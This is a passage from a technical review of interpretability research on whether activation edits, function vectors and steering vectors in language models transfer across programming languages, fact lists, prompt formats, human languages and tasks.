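The directions of the edits also suggest that modifiers depend partly on the function. In Gemma-4-31B, edits for the same modifier on different functions pointed in similar directions, but edits for related modifiers on the same function were even more alike. Some of the similarity between edits on the same function arises because they subtract the same state. For example, "squared sum minus sum" and "doubled sum minus sum" would have a cosine of 0.5 even if the three states were equally long and at right angles to one another. Edits on different functions don't subtract the same state, so their similarity is better evidence for a shared modifier.

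### Iteration in Haskell and in Java

Strategy edits are the clearest example of edits that carry over something of their donors' language. Christensen and colleagues computed some of these edits from a single language instead of an average across languages. The resulting program was often identical to the one the model wrote when asked for the strategy in words, but sometimes differed when the donor language was very different from the program's language.

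In one case, Gemma received an edit for iteration from Haskell while writing Java. It wrote valid Java, but used a stream reduction, which combines values step by step without an explicit loop, similar to how Haskell programmers usually handle such a task. When asked in words for iteration in Java, Gemma wrote a different program.

In other cases, the two strategies were harder to tell apart. Haskell has no built-in "while" loop, and its programmers often write an iteration as a function that calls itself and passes the running total along. With an iteration edit from Haskell, Gemma-4-31B wrote a Java method of this kind for the sum of squared digits. When asked in words, it used a "while" loop. With a recursion edit from Haskell, Gemma-4-26B-A4B wrote a JavaScript program with no recursion, which split the number into digits and reduced them to a total. A single program is not enough to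 tell whether the edit imposed a Haskell version of the strategy or failed to impose the strategy at all, but the Java method suggests that the donor's style can carry over.

Christensen and colleagues therefore allow that strategy and language may interact. This is plausible because the right way to iterate depends on the language's features. An interaction would also explain why strategy edits worked better when they were taken from the recipient's own language than when they were averaged over other contexts.

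### Transplanting a single example

All these edits relied on English descriptions. Christensen and colleagues also tested whether a model could reuse its state from reading one program to write the same function in another language. The prompt showed a program, followed by a 39-token instruction to write "the function above". The researchers copied the suffix state into a prompt with no example, and only then named the target language. This replaces the second prompt's state instead of adding a difference to it, so it tests whether the state is usable in other languages, not whether it is additive.

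They used two ordinary functions and two invented ones. The ordinary functions return the number of distinct digits and the difference between the largest and smallest digit. The first invented function adds one to every digit before summing, so 234 gives 12. The second does the same but counts repeated digits once, so 2334 also gives 12.

States from a single example produced correct programs in 93 to 100% of trials, depending on the model, and the recipient alone never did. For the two Gemma models and Qwen, these rates include only language pairs for which the model could write the program without attending to the example. Counting every excluded pair as a failure would lower the rate to 73% for Gemma-4-31B and 48% for Qwen.

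Averaging the states from several languages worked almost as well for the ordinary functions, with 76 successes in 80 trials. For the invented functions, it sometimes did much worse:

| Model | One added to every digit: average | Single example | Distinct digits only: average | Single example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 of 10 | 42 of 50 | 1 of 10 | 54 of 64 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 9 of 10 | 69 of 71 | 4 of 9 | 27 of 32 |
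| Qwen3.6-27B | 10 of 10 | 26 of 27 | 7 of 8 | 13 of 13 |
| RWKV7-13.3B | 9 of 10 | 81 of 81 | 8 of 10 | 71 of 71 |

With the average state for the first invented function, Gemma-4-31B wrote an ordinary digit sum in all ten languages, without the extra step. This would happen if the model stores the digit sum the same way for every language but stores the extra step partly in directions that depend on the language, so that averaging preserves the digit sum and weakens the extra step. The states for different languages might instead lie along a curve, so that their average corresponds to a simpler function. The other three models mostly kept the step, so averaging does not generally remove it.

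The researchers tested whether the transplanted state is just a copy of the example by using donors and recipients in the same language. When the two Gemma models and Qwen could see the example, they reproduced it exactly in at least 35 of 40 trials. After a transplant, they did so at most once in 40, though 18 to 32 of the programs were correct. Their states evidently hold enough to rebuild the function but not the text. RWKV, however, still reproduced the example exactly in 35 of 40 trials after a transplant. Its perfect score across languages could therefore come from translating a stored program, without an abstract representation of the function.

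Fine-tuning provided some evidence that does not depend on the suffix state. Each fine-tuning run used nine Python examples of a single new function, made by pairing three descriptions with three implementations. The capable models could then write each function in more than one other language, though not in all of them. Pythia learned the function in Python but did not write it in any other language.

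### A model that keeps the task elsewhere

Edits to the suffix largely failed in Mistral-Small-3.2. When the description remained visible, the model followed it instead of the edit. When Christensen and colleagues blocked the description, edits succeeded more often, but the model largely lost its ability to write correct code. The ceiling at the suffix was low, as in the full-attention synthetic model.

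They therefore also tried editing Mistral's hidden states while it was writing. For the static version, they had the model read the same program after each of two donor prompts, such as one asking for a sum and one for a product. They averaged the difference in hidden states over the whole program and over many pairs, then added the resulting vector at every layer for every new token. The best strength was 0.25, compared with the 1 they used at the suffix.

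In the dynamic version, the researchers recomputed the vector for each new token. They appended everything the recipient had written so far to each donor prompt, ran the model again, and took the new difference. The edit can therefore change as the program develops, with one vector where the running total starts and another where the model updates it. Christensen and colleagues conclude that a reusable representation in Mistral could be in the description, in the program so far, or in a mixture of places that includes the suffix.

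The dynamic edit is also a weaker test of transfer. Its donors are given the recipient's unfinished program, so if that program is in Java, their input includes Java too. At each step, the model can work out from that code what a product would require next, and the difference vector can carry that answer to the recipient. The static vector avoids this problem because it stays the same throughout the program and comes only from donors in other languages.

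## Do edits transfer between contexts that state different facts?

Edits computed from some lists of facts can change which fact a model reports from a completely different list. This is more surprising than transfer between programming languages, because a product of digits is the same in Java and in Rust, but "What does Bob eat?" has an answer only in a list that mentions Bob. Yet Zhou found that an edit from "What does Alice eat?" to "What does Bob eat?" worked in lists about other people and other foods. The vector encodes a move from the first fact in a list to the second, rather than Alice or Bob.

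### A context offset and a fact address

Zhou's main experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each model, Zhou added the edit to the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, at one layer roughly half to three quarters of the way through the model.

The hypothesis is that the state for a question q about a list C is

h(C, q) = c_C + a_p + error

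The context offset c_C is the same for every question about that list. The number p is the place in the list of the fact needed to answer q, and a_p is the fact address for that place, which is the same for every list. This is the additive hypothesis, with the place in the list as the attribute. Zhou also assumes that later layers use the address to retrieve the fact at place p in the current list.

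Without the error, switching from the first fact to the second changes the state by

(c_C + a₂) − (c_C + a₁) = a₂ − a₁

No name or food appears in the result, so the change should be the same in every list. Now suppose that the two sentences swap places but the questions stay the same. Alice's fact is now second and Bob's is first, so switching from Alice to Bob changes the state by

(c_C + a₁) − (c_C + a₂) = −(a₂ − a₁)

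The edit should therefore reverse. If the model represented the question by the person it names, swapping the sentences would make no difference.

Both predictions held approximately. For 64 new pairs of names, the average cosine between the change and the edit was 0.93 in Qwen, 0.88 in Gemma and 0.92 in Llama. The cosines between the edits for the two sentence orders were −0.93, −0.82 and −0.85. The cosines had the same signs in eleven other models. The weakest reversal was −0.44, in Gemma-3-4B without instruction tuning.

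The addresses account for only part of what differs between questions. In four-fact lists that were not used in the estimate, they explained 66% of the variation between questions about the same list in Qwen, 29% in Gemma and 49% in Llama. Zhou also compared lists that used the same four names in different orders, and found that knowing which person the question named explained at most 10 percentage points more of the variation than the address alone.

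### Moving the edit to a new list

Zhou used lists of four facts and tested all twelve possible moves from one fact to another, so that an edit could not succeed just by suppressing the right answer. The recipient lists had new names and foods. If a list begins "Petra eats the buckwheat. Freya eats the amaranth" and the question is about Petra, the edit from the first fact to the second should produce "amaranth". Zhou counted an edit as successful only if the model gave the complete expected answer.

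| | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit from other lists | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Ceiling | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |
| Matched random control | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Given these ceilings, the lower scores in Gemma and Llama do not mean that the edited state lacks control over the answer.

The edit depends on the model having read the facts. Difference vectors that Zhou computed from prompts containing only the questions never produced the target answer. Vectors from prompts that listed the names without the facts succeeded in at most 3.9% of trials. At the same length, vectors from full lists succeeded in 71.3% of trials in Qwen and 41.7% in Gemma, but only 10.3% in Llama, where the comparison is less decisive.

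The relation in the donor lists made little difference. Zhou tested six relations, such as owning an animal or visiting a city. An edit computed only from "eats" and rescaled to the right length performed within five percentage points of each relation's own edit.

Edits computed from lists also worked in short paragraphs, which stated the facts in sentences such as "For lunch, Petra had the buckwheat" and separated them with unrelated sentences. Success fell from 80.5% on lists to 44.5% on paragraphs in Qwen, from 52.2% to 42.4% in Gemma and from 29.3% to 14.0% in Llama. Edits computed from paragraphs did no better on paragraphs, so the drop comes from the recipients rather than from a mismatch between donors and recipients.

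Zhou also replaced the recipient's whole final-token state with the state from one donor list. If the donor's question was about its third fact, for example, the recipient should answer with its own third fact. As a control, the donor's question was about the same place in the list as the recipient's, which should leave the answer unchanged. These tests used only one order of facts, in which the ordinary edit scored lower:

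| Target answers | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edit | 55.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% |
| Whole state, donor asked about the target place | 80.9% | 72.0% | 51.3% |
| Whole state, donor asked about the recipient's original place | 1.7% | 13.9% | 6.1% |

The models rarely gave the donor's complete answer, so the state mainly determined which fact to retrieve, while the food came from the recipient's list. Whole states may have done better than edits because an edit leaves in place anything else that the original question contributed to the state. In Gemma, the state at this layer already contained some information about the original answer.

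### From the first fact to the second

Rearranging the facts shows most clearly what the edit encodes. In another experiment, each list stated what two people eat and what they carry. The original order was what Alice eats, what Alice carries, what Bob eats and what Bob carries, so switching from what Alice eats to what Bob eats means moving from the first fact to the third. If a new list gives what Alice eats, what Bob carries, what Alice carries and what Bob eats, the same switch means moving from the first fact to the fourth.

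Zhou compared three edits on rearranged lists. The first came from the same pair of questions in the original order. The second came from whichever questions in the original order matched the new places in the list. For the third, Zhou recomputed the edit from donor lists in the new order. For changes of person, the results were as follows:

| How the edit was chosen | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
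| Same pair of questions | 9.0% | 17.6% | 6.2% |
| Same places in the list | 69.7% | 40.8% | 15.7% |
| Recomputed in the new order | 80.9% | 61.1% | 16.4% |
| Ceiling | 90.2% | 79.2% | 29.8% |

Most of the failure in Qwen came from choosing the wrong vector, so an experimenter who kept the label "Alice to Bob" would have wrongly concluded that the edit barely transfers. The remaining gap between the second and third rows, especially in Gemma, suggests that place in the list does not fully describe the edit.

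The algebra of interactions leads to the same point. If the person is the attribute and the sentence order is the context, the edits for the two orders in a two-fact list are 2(A + I) and 2(A − I), where A is the person's contribution and I is the interaction between person and order. The addresses make these edits exact opposites, so A = 0. The whole effect is then an interaction, and averaging the edits over both orders would give a zero vector. If the attribute is instead the place in the list, the same states are additive.

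In these lists, each name came in the same position among the names as its fact did among the facts. To separate the two orders, Zhou used lists such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", where Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. Edits chosen by the order of facts succeeded in 65.3% of trials in Qwen, 34.0% in Gemma and 12.1% in Llama. Edits chosen by the order of names never produced the answer that this order predicted.

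Order also explains the answers better than distance in tokens does. Zhou lengthened some facts so that order and distance predicted different answers. The models gave the answer predicted by order more often, by 72 percentage points in Qwen, 59 in Gemma and 28 in Llama.

### Later facts are harder to reach

The addresses of later facts lie closer together. In lists of eight facts, the distance between the last two addresses was 44% of the distance between the first two in Qwen, 13% in Gemma and 25% in Llama. This makes later facts easier to confuse. If the model retrieves the fact with the nearest address, an error of more than half the distance to a neighbouring address can make it select the wrong fact.

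Suppose the error in any direction is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the nearest other address is 2σ away, the error passes the halfway point in that direction 16% of the time, so success can be at most 84%. If the distance is σ, the limit is 69%. In Zhou's data, the distance to the nearest address explained 82% of the variation in success within models.

Qwen's overall success rate fell from 76% with four facts to 50% with six and 34% with eight. Edits aimed at the first fact still worked in 82 to 95% of trials. Success was lowest for facts near the middle and usually slightly higher for the last one. Zhou compares this pattern to how people recall lists.

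Adding facts does not move the earlier addresses much. When Zhou cut eight-fact lists short, the direction from the first address to a later one hardly changed (median cosine 0.99). Adding the move from the first fact to the second and the move from the second to the third also gave a vector almost parallel to the direct move from the first to the third, with average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99 over all such paths.

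### Why changes of person and relation do not add

Moves along a path add up, but a change of person and a change of relation that start from the same fact need not add up to the change of both. Suppose the addresses are single numbers and the facts are in their original order, with a₁ = 0 for what Alice eats, a₂ = 1 for what Alice carries, a₃ = 2 for what Bob eats and a₄ = 4 for what Bob carries. From what Alice eats, changing the person adds 2 and changing the relation adds 1, which makes 3, but changing both adds 4.

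If the last two facts swap places, changing the person adds 4 and changing the relation still adds 1. The sum is now 5, but the required change is 2. The error depends on the order of the facts, even though the states contain nothing specific to a combination of person and relation.

An edit for the joint change succeeded in 68.5% of trials in Qwen, 57.1% in Gemma and 26.0% in Llama. The sum of the two separate edits succeeded in 43.8%, 44.0% and 18.8%, respectively. The measured interactions pointed partly in the direction predicted from the addresses, with average cosines of 0.38 to 0.47. When Zhou shuffled the order labels, the average cosine was −0.02. The addresses therefore explain some of the interaction, but probably not all.

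### A narrow range of layers

The edit works only in a few layers. In early layers, even the ceiling intervention has no effect, because the final token's state does not yet control the answer. In Qwen, which has 28 layers, the edit succeeded in at least 10% of trials only at layers 18 to 22 (counting from 0). In Gemma, it succeeded in 44.3% of trials at layer 22 but in none at layer 23, where the ceiling intervention still succeeded in 96%.

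This is probably because the model has started to retrieve the answer. Once the state contains "pear tart" rather than "second fact", the difference between two questions depends on the foods in that list. An average over lists then no longer gives the right change. The addresses explained 29% of the variation at layer 22 and only 5% at layer 23.

The same change appears when whole states are swapped in from another list. In one example, Gemma was answering a question about the first food in its list, apple crumble, and the swapped-in state came from a question about the second food in the donor list, baked trout. With the swap at layer 22, Gemma answered "pear tart", the second food in its own list. With the swap at the last layer, it answered "baked apple crumble", which combines the first word of the donor's food with the original answer.

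Between these stages, replacing the whole state can work where an edit fails. From layer 17 to layer 21 in Llama, the edit succeeded in under 1% of trials, while replacing the whole state succeeded in 30 to 36%. A failed edit at these layers shows only that adding an average difference no longer changes the state correctly, and the state may still contain the address.

### How fact addresses develop in training

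Zhou tested ten versions of another model, OLMo-2-7B, saved at different points in training. After 5 billion tokens, the edits for the two sentence orders had a cosine of +0.98, so at this stage the vector depended on the people. It was not shared between people, since the average cosine with new pairs of names was only 0.09.

By 42 billion tokens, the cosine between the two orders had fallen to −0.61, and the share of variation explained by the addresses at the model's best layer had risen from 0 to 52%. The model still answered only half the questions correctly. At 17 billion tokens, the addresses already explained 29%, although the model was right only 25% of the time, no better than guessing among four foods. The organisation by place therefore appeared before the model could use it reliably.

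After that, transfer fell and then partly recovered. At layer 16, the edit succeeded in 50% of trials after 210 billion tokens, 15% after 3.9 trillion, and 33% in the final model. The corresponding ceilings were 57%, 24% and 62%. Zhou attributes the dip to a shift in which layers perform each step, so tests at a single layer can misrepresent how a model develops.

Experiments with small models suggest that varied training data encourages this kind of representation. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained models on sequences of arbitrary tokens in new pairings, structured like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the next word should be "tall". Swapping the average vectors for the first and second pairs switched the answer in 100% of trials with a large vocabulary, but in only 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens. The rate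 was 44% when each token had appeared in training only as a name or only as an attribute. The swap also worked in 100% of trials on a network without attention, so it does not require attention.

### Identifiers attached to names and attributes

Zhou's edit changes the state after the question, but the stated facts must also contain something that an address can match. Earlier work had found a candidate. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied prompts stating, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, followed by a question about the city where one of them lives. They proposed that the model adds the same binding identifier to the representations of Alice and France, and a different one to those of Bob and Thailand. Each identifier consists of one vector for the name and one for the attribute:

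state at a name = vector for the name + identifier vector for names

state at an attribute = vector for the attribute + identifier vector for attributes

Feng and Steinhardt computed the difference between the second identifier and the first by averaging over many prompts and subtracting. They added this difference to the state at the first country and subtracted it from the state at the second. LLaMA-30b then matched each person with the other country, and its accuracy, judged by the original facts, fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Exchanging the identifiers of both the names and the countries restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

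These differences also transferred between tasks. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the differences between identifiers in prompts with three people and three countries with differences computed elsewhere. Accuracy was 88% with differences from the same task, 80% with those from sentences about favourite foods, and 71% with those from sentences about coloured shapes. Guessing would give 33%. In a multiple-choice task, however, a related model linked each answer's letter directly to its text instead of using this mechanism.

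*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes how a model can use a question to find the right identifier. According to the paper, the model marks each character or object as the first or second of its kind, regardless of the word used. One copy of this mark, the address, sits beside the information to retrieve. Another copy, the pointer, reaches a later token, where attention matches it to the address. In these terms, Feng and Steinhardt edited the marks on the facts, while Zhou edited the pointer that the question produces.

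This also helps to explain why the last token is a good place for the edit. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave CodeLlama-13B descriptions of objects in seven boxes, followed by instructions that added, moved or removed objects. At the last token, probes predicted whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy (chance was about 50%). Probes for which box each object was in stayed below 30% (chance was about 12%). The model evidently gathered the relevant information once the question was clear, instead of keeping a record of every box.

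Zhou's lists never change, so they do not show how updates affect addresses. Tang and colleagues found that models handled the removal of an object by making it a less likely answer in general, which does not involve changing an address.

### Retrieval by name as well as by place

Place in the list is only one of the ways in which a model finds a fact. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, distinguished three ways by swapping whole states between lists that shared their names and foods. In one example, the recipient's list is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", and the question is about Tim. The donor's list is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", and its question is about Ann. The recipient's answer after the swap reveals what it used from the donor's state:

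| Mechanism | What the donor's state specifies | Recipient's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second fact | jam |
| Lexical | The fact about Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie", wherever it occurs | pie |

In lists of 20 facts, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many other answers came from positions near the one that the donor's state specified, as one would expect if neighboring facts have similar addresses. The pattern was similar in nine models. For one of them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three mechanisms to predict the probability of each possible answer. The predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. Predictions from position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every answer as equally likely.

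Zhou's design could not detect the other two mechanisms in the same way, because its donor and recipient lists shared no names or foods. A reference to "Ann" or "pie" had nothing to match in the recipient list. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed the matching words from their own recipients, only the positional mechanism remained. Success with new names therefore shows that models have a reusable positional signal, but it does not show that they normally ignore names. Zhou acknowledges that long lists also involve the other mechanisms.

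They may also explain part of the gap between the edit and the ceiling. An edit from the first fact to the second changes the positional signal but not any signal from the original name, which still favours the first fact. The ceiling intervention replaces both. If so, the edit would be weakest in the middle of long lists, where the positional signal was least precise.

How much a model relies on position depends partly on its design. Most current models use rotary position encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) compared 13 models that apply the same encoding in every layer with nine that vary or omit it in some layers. All 13 relied on position more than any of the nine did. Among answers that matched one of the three mechanisms, position accounted for 65% in Qwen2.5-72B, one of the 13, and 22% in the smallest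 Gemma-4 model, one of the nine.

To isolate the cause, Enouen and Galhotra compared small models that differed only in these features. Restricting some layers to nearby text did not reduce the use of position. Removing the position encoding from the remaining layers as well cut the ratio of positional to other retrieval from 0.30 to 0.14. The accuracy of a probe for a fact's place in the list fell from 95% to 83%, while that of a probe for the fact's object stayed at 99%.

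This fits the finding that edits transferred better in Qwen2.5, which has the standard design, than in Gemma-3, which has a mixed one. But Zhou's edits worked least well in Llama-3.1, which also has the standard design. Llama-3.1-8B relied on position less than any other standard model that Enouen and Galhotra tested, but still more than Gemma-3, so reliance on position cannot by itself explain how well the edits transfer.

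## Do edits transfer across prompt formats, human languages and tasks?

In the language models tested so far, vectors for the meaning of a simple word transfer well between human languages. Vectors for a task such as "give the antonym" transfer between similar prompts, but less reliably between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. Transfer is harder to predict for broader behaviours, such as mentioning a hint that came with a question. Success depends heavily on the recipient, and vectors that point in very different directions can have similar effects.

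### Function vectors

Zhou's edits changed which fact a model reported, but a function vector changes the task it performs on a word, such as giving its opposite or translating it. If a prompt reads "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", a capable model will probably continue with "dirty", even though the prompt never names the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry the task from the examples to the last token.

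They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, many prompts for each task and recorded each attention head's average output at the last token. Then they scrambled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer showed a task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the intact prompts. A head scored highly if this raised the probability of the right answer. The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the ten highest-scoring of the 448 heads.

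Todd and colleagues gave models prompts with no examples and added this vector to the last token's hidden state, about a third of the way through the model's layers. Across six tasks, accuracy rose from 6% to 58% in GPT-J and from 8% to 84% in Llama 2 70B. These figures count only words that the model got right when given ten examples. The vectors also worked in other prompt formats, though less consistently. With 20 new templates, GPT-J's average accuracy without examples rose from 6% to 40%. In sentences beginning 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', the antonym vector raised accuracy from 0.3% to 68%.

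These results do not hold for every model. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested function vectors on models from many families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. With the usual settings, the vector recovered 90% of five-example accuracy in only 20% of model-task combinations. Searching for the best strength and number of heads raised this to 52%. In one Mistral model, the vector for capital cities did nothing until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), function vectors tended to work only when they came from the colons in a prompt, and the researchers could not get them to work without examples in Gemma 3. A function vector may therefore fail because of how or where researchers built it, not because it cannot transfer.

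Unlike a concept-edit vector, a function vector is an average rather than a difference, so the context does not cancel. In the notation of the additive hypothesis, it contains F(f) + C(c) instead of F(f∗) − F(f). Adding it to a recipient therefore also adds whatever the heads contribute because of the donors' format.

### Open-ended and multiple-choice prompts

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested how much of a function vector depends on format. They used seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tenses and plurals. Each appeared in open-ended English prompts, in open-ended French or Spanish prompts, and in English multiple-choice prompts, which the model answered with a letter. They ran 50 prompts for each combination of concept and format, 1,050 in total, through two Llama 3.1 models (8B and 70B) and two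 Qwen 2.5 models (7B and 72B).

Function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from one type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though they covered all seven concepts. The vectors still grouped by format when the multiple-choice prompts asked for a word instead of a letter, so the form of the answer does not explain the difference.

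The cosines do not establish Opiełka and colleagues' conclusion that function vectors contain no shared concept that a linear method could read in every format. If format contributed 90% of a vector's squared length and concept the other 10%, with the contributions of different formats and concepts all at right angles to one another, two concepts in the same format would have a cosine of 0.9, and one concept in two formats would have a cosine of 0.1. These numbers resemble the measured ones, but each vector would be an exact sum of a format part and a concept part, so the difference between "antonym" and "synonym" would be the same in both formats. A fairer test would subtract one concept's function vector from another's within each format, then compare the differences across formats.

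Another of their experiments suggests that head outputs do have some effect across formats. In Llama 3.1 70B, they took head outputs from intact prompts and inserted them into scrambled prompts in another format or language. The best head's output from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer in open-ended English prompts by an average of 23 percentage points. When the outputs came from open-ended French prompts, the best gain was 41 points. From open-ended English to multiple choice, the best gain was only 2 points. Either the task did not transfer in that direction, or no single head has much influence on a multiple-choice answer.

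### Concept vectors

Opiełka and colleagues also selected heads in a different way. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs for every pair of prompts. They then measured how well these similarities matched a table with 1 for pairs that share a concept and 0 for all other pairs. A head scores highly if, for example, its outputs for antonym prompts are similar across formats but differ from its outputs for prompts about other concepts. Summing the outputs of the top-scoring heads gives a concept vector.

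To compare the two kinds of vector, the researchers wrote prompts that mixed three examples of one concept with two examples of translation into French. Without steering, the models tended to translate the final word. Each vector was supposed to make them follow the other concept instead. For the word "salty", antonym vectors raised the probability of these tokens the most in Llama 3.1 70B:

| Format of the donors | Function vector | Concept vector |
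|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", by 56 points | "sweet", by 49 points |
| Open-ended French | "su", as in "sucré", by 31 points | "sweet", by 54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, by 53 points | "sweet", by 35 points |

Over all prompts, function vectors usually had the larger effect when donors and recipients shared a format, and concept vectors were more consistent when the formats differed. A vector that still contains C(c) would be expected to produce the opening bracket, because the letters in the multiple-choice prompts were in brackets. Concept vectors are also averages and retain some of the format, but less than function vectors do. In a further test, concept vectors from English prompts transferred the antonym task to Spanish prompts, and the model produced Spanish antonyms.

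However, concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples. They could strengthen a task already in the prompt but, unlike function vectors, could not introduce one.

The two methods select largely different heads. The top five heads for function vectors and the top five for concept vectors did not overlap in any of the four models, and in Llama 3.1 70B the top 100 of each shared only six. Finding a stable antonym direction therefore does not identify what makes the model produce antonyms, and the heads that produce them may carry a lot of information about format.

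The separation may be less complete than it appears from the lists. Replacing one head at a time can miss a head if other heads do the same thing, and Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads might be a backup. They also used the same prompts to select the concept heads for consistency and to show that consistency, so the steering results are more independent evidence.

Some concepts have no stable vector. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, an earlier study of the Llama models, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) found none for "previous" and "next". The states for "Monday to Tuesday" and for picking the letter after an asterisk did not group together, although both tasks require finding the next item. By contrast, concept vectors for antonyms and categories could be correct even when the model's answer was wrong.

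### Words across human languages

Evidence for shared representations is stronger when the context is a human language. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, gave Llama 2 7B prompts with five translated words, followed by a sixth for the model to translate. In one example, the donor prompt asked for "book" from German into Italian, and the recipient prompt asked for "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the last token from the donor to the recipient, at one layer at a time:

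| Layers | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

In the middle group of layers, the copied state already specifies Italian but not yet the word to translate, so the model still takes "lemon" from the recipient's prompt. The output language therefore reaches the last token before the concept does, and one can change the language without changing the concept.

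To change only the concept, Dumas and colleagues edited an earlier position, the last token of the word "lemon". They replaced its states with those from the donor's word for "book", from a given layer onward. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model wrote "book" in Chinese.

These results could mean that the model represents "book" the same way in every language, or that it stores a German version of "book" and has a separate procedure for each pair of languages. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for one concept over donor prompts with five different pairs of input and output languages. If each language had its own version, the average would be a mixture that no procedure could handle. Instead, the probability of the right Chinese word rose.

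The additive hypothesis predicts that averaging across languages does no harm, because the concept's contribution is the same in every language and the language-dependent parts partly cancel. Averaging over different prompts for a single language pair did not raise the probability, so the gain came from mixing languages rather than from reducing noise between prompts. Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote. This may be because a word with two meanings in German rarely has the same two meanings in Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, so the donors usually share only one meaning.

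Dumas and colleagues found the same improvement in several other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23, which was trained specifically to be multilingual. They also tried another task, inserting the averaged states into prompts that asked for a definition. The model described the donor's concept about as well as it did when prompted directly, or better. This worked whether the donor prompts asked for translations or for definitions.

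Like the transplants between programming languages, these experiments replaced whole states, so they do not test additivity. Dumas and colleagues also used simple, concrete words and did not test words specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of being alone in the woods). Concept and language are more likely to interact in such words.

Edits may transfer more easily between human languages than between prompt formats. Opiełka and colleagues (2025) found that function vectors for the same concept were similar in two languages as long as the prompts were open-ended. A French antonym prompt calls for the same operation as an English one, whereas a multiple-choice prompt also requires the model to compare options and find the right letter.

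### Steering vectors for broader behaviours

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence that difference vectors for personality traits and attitudes transfer unevenly. They used 40 datasets of two-choice questions in which one answer showed a behaviour, such as willingness to accept new goals. For each question, they took the hidden state after the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and subtracted the hidden state after the other answer's letter. They averaged these differences and added the result to the hidden states of Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on new questions.

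The vectors were unreliable even without a change of context. In several datasets, they made the matching answer less likely for almost half of the questions. This was partly due to the letter of the matching answer. The vector for accepting new goals worked better when that letter was B, and a vector for a model's awareness of being a language model worked better when it was A. This reflects an interaction between the behaviour and the letter, not a simple imbalance, because the donors contained equal numbers of A and B answers.

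Tan and colleagues then applied the vectors to prompts with an added instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually worked on the new ones too, but the average effect was smaller, especially in Qwen. Transfer was better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in the two settings. This is a drawback because people mostly want to steer a model towards behaviour it does not already show.

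Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which vectors would work, using Llama-2-7b-Chat and 36 datasets of the same kind. Steering moved about a third of all questions the wrong way, and from 3% to 50% in individual datasets. For each dataset, they computed the cosine between each pair's difference and the mean difference, then averaged these cosines. Datasets with higher average cosines had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

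Part of this relation is arithmetic. Suppose that every difference eᵢ has length 1, and let s be their mean. Then

average of cos(eᵢ, s) = average of (eᵢ · s) / |s| = (s · s) / |s| = |s|

The agreement equals the length of the steering vector. Braun and colleagues mostly added the vector at its natural length, so datasets with low agreement were also steered less strongly. This could explain smaller effects, but it does not readily explain effects in the wrong direction, because shortening a vector normally shrinks its effect without reversing it. A follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), likewise attributes the failures mainly to inconsistent directions rather than inconsistent lengths.

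Agreement between finished vectors was much less informative. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven kinds of donor prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or the answer's letter. The cosine similarities between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but no kind of vector clearly did better than the others on the test questions, which all had the same plain format.

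### Different directions, similar effects

In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (July 2026), Nguyen, Cox and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they moved vectors between datasets. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and wanted the models to mention the cue in their written reasoning. Each vector was the mean state for responses that mentioned the cue minus the mean for responses that did not. They rescaled it to a fixed length and added it at every token the model wrote.

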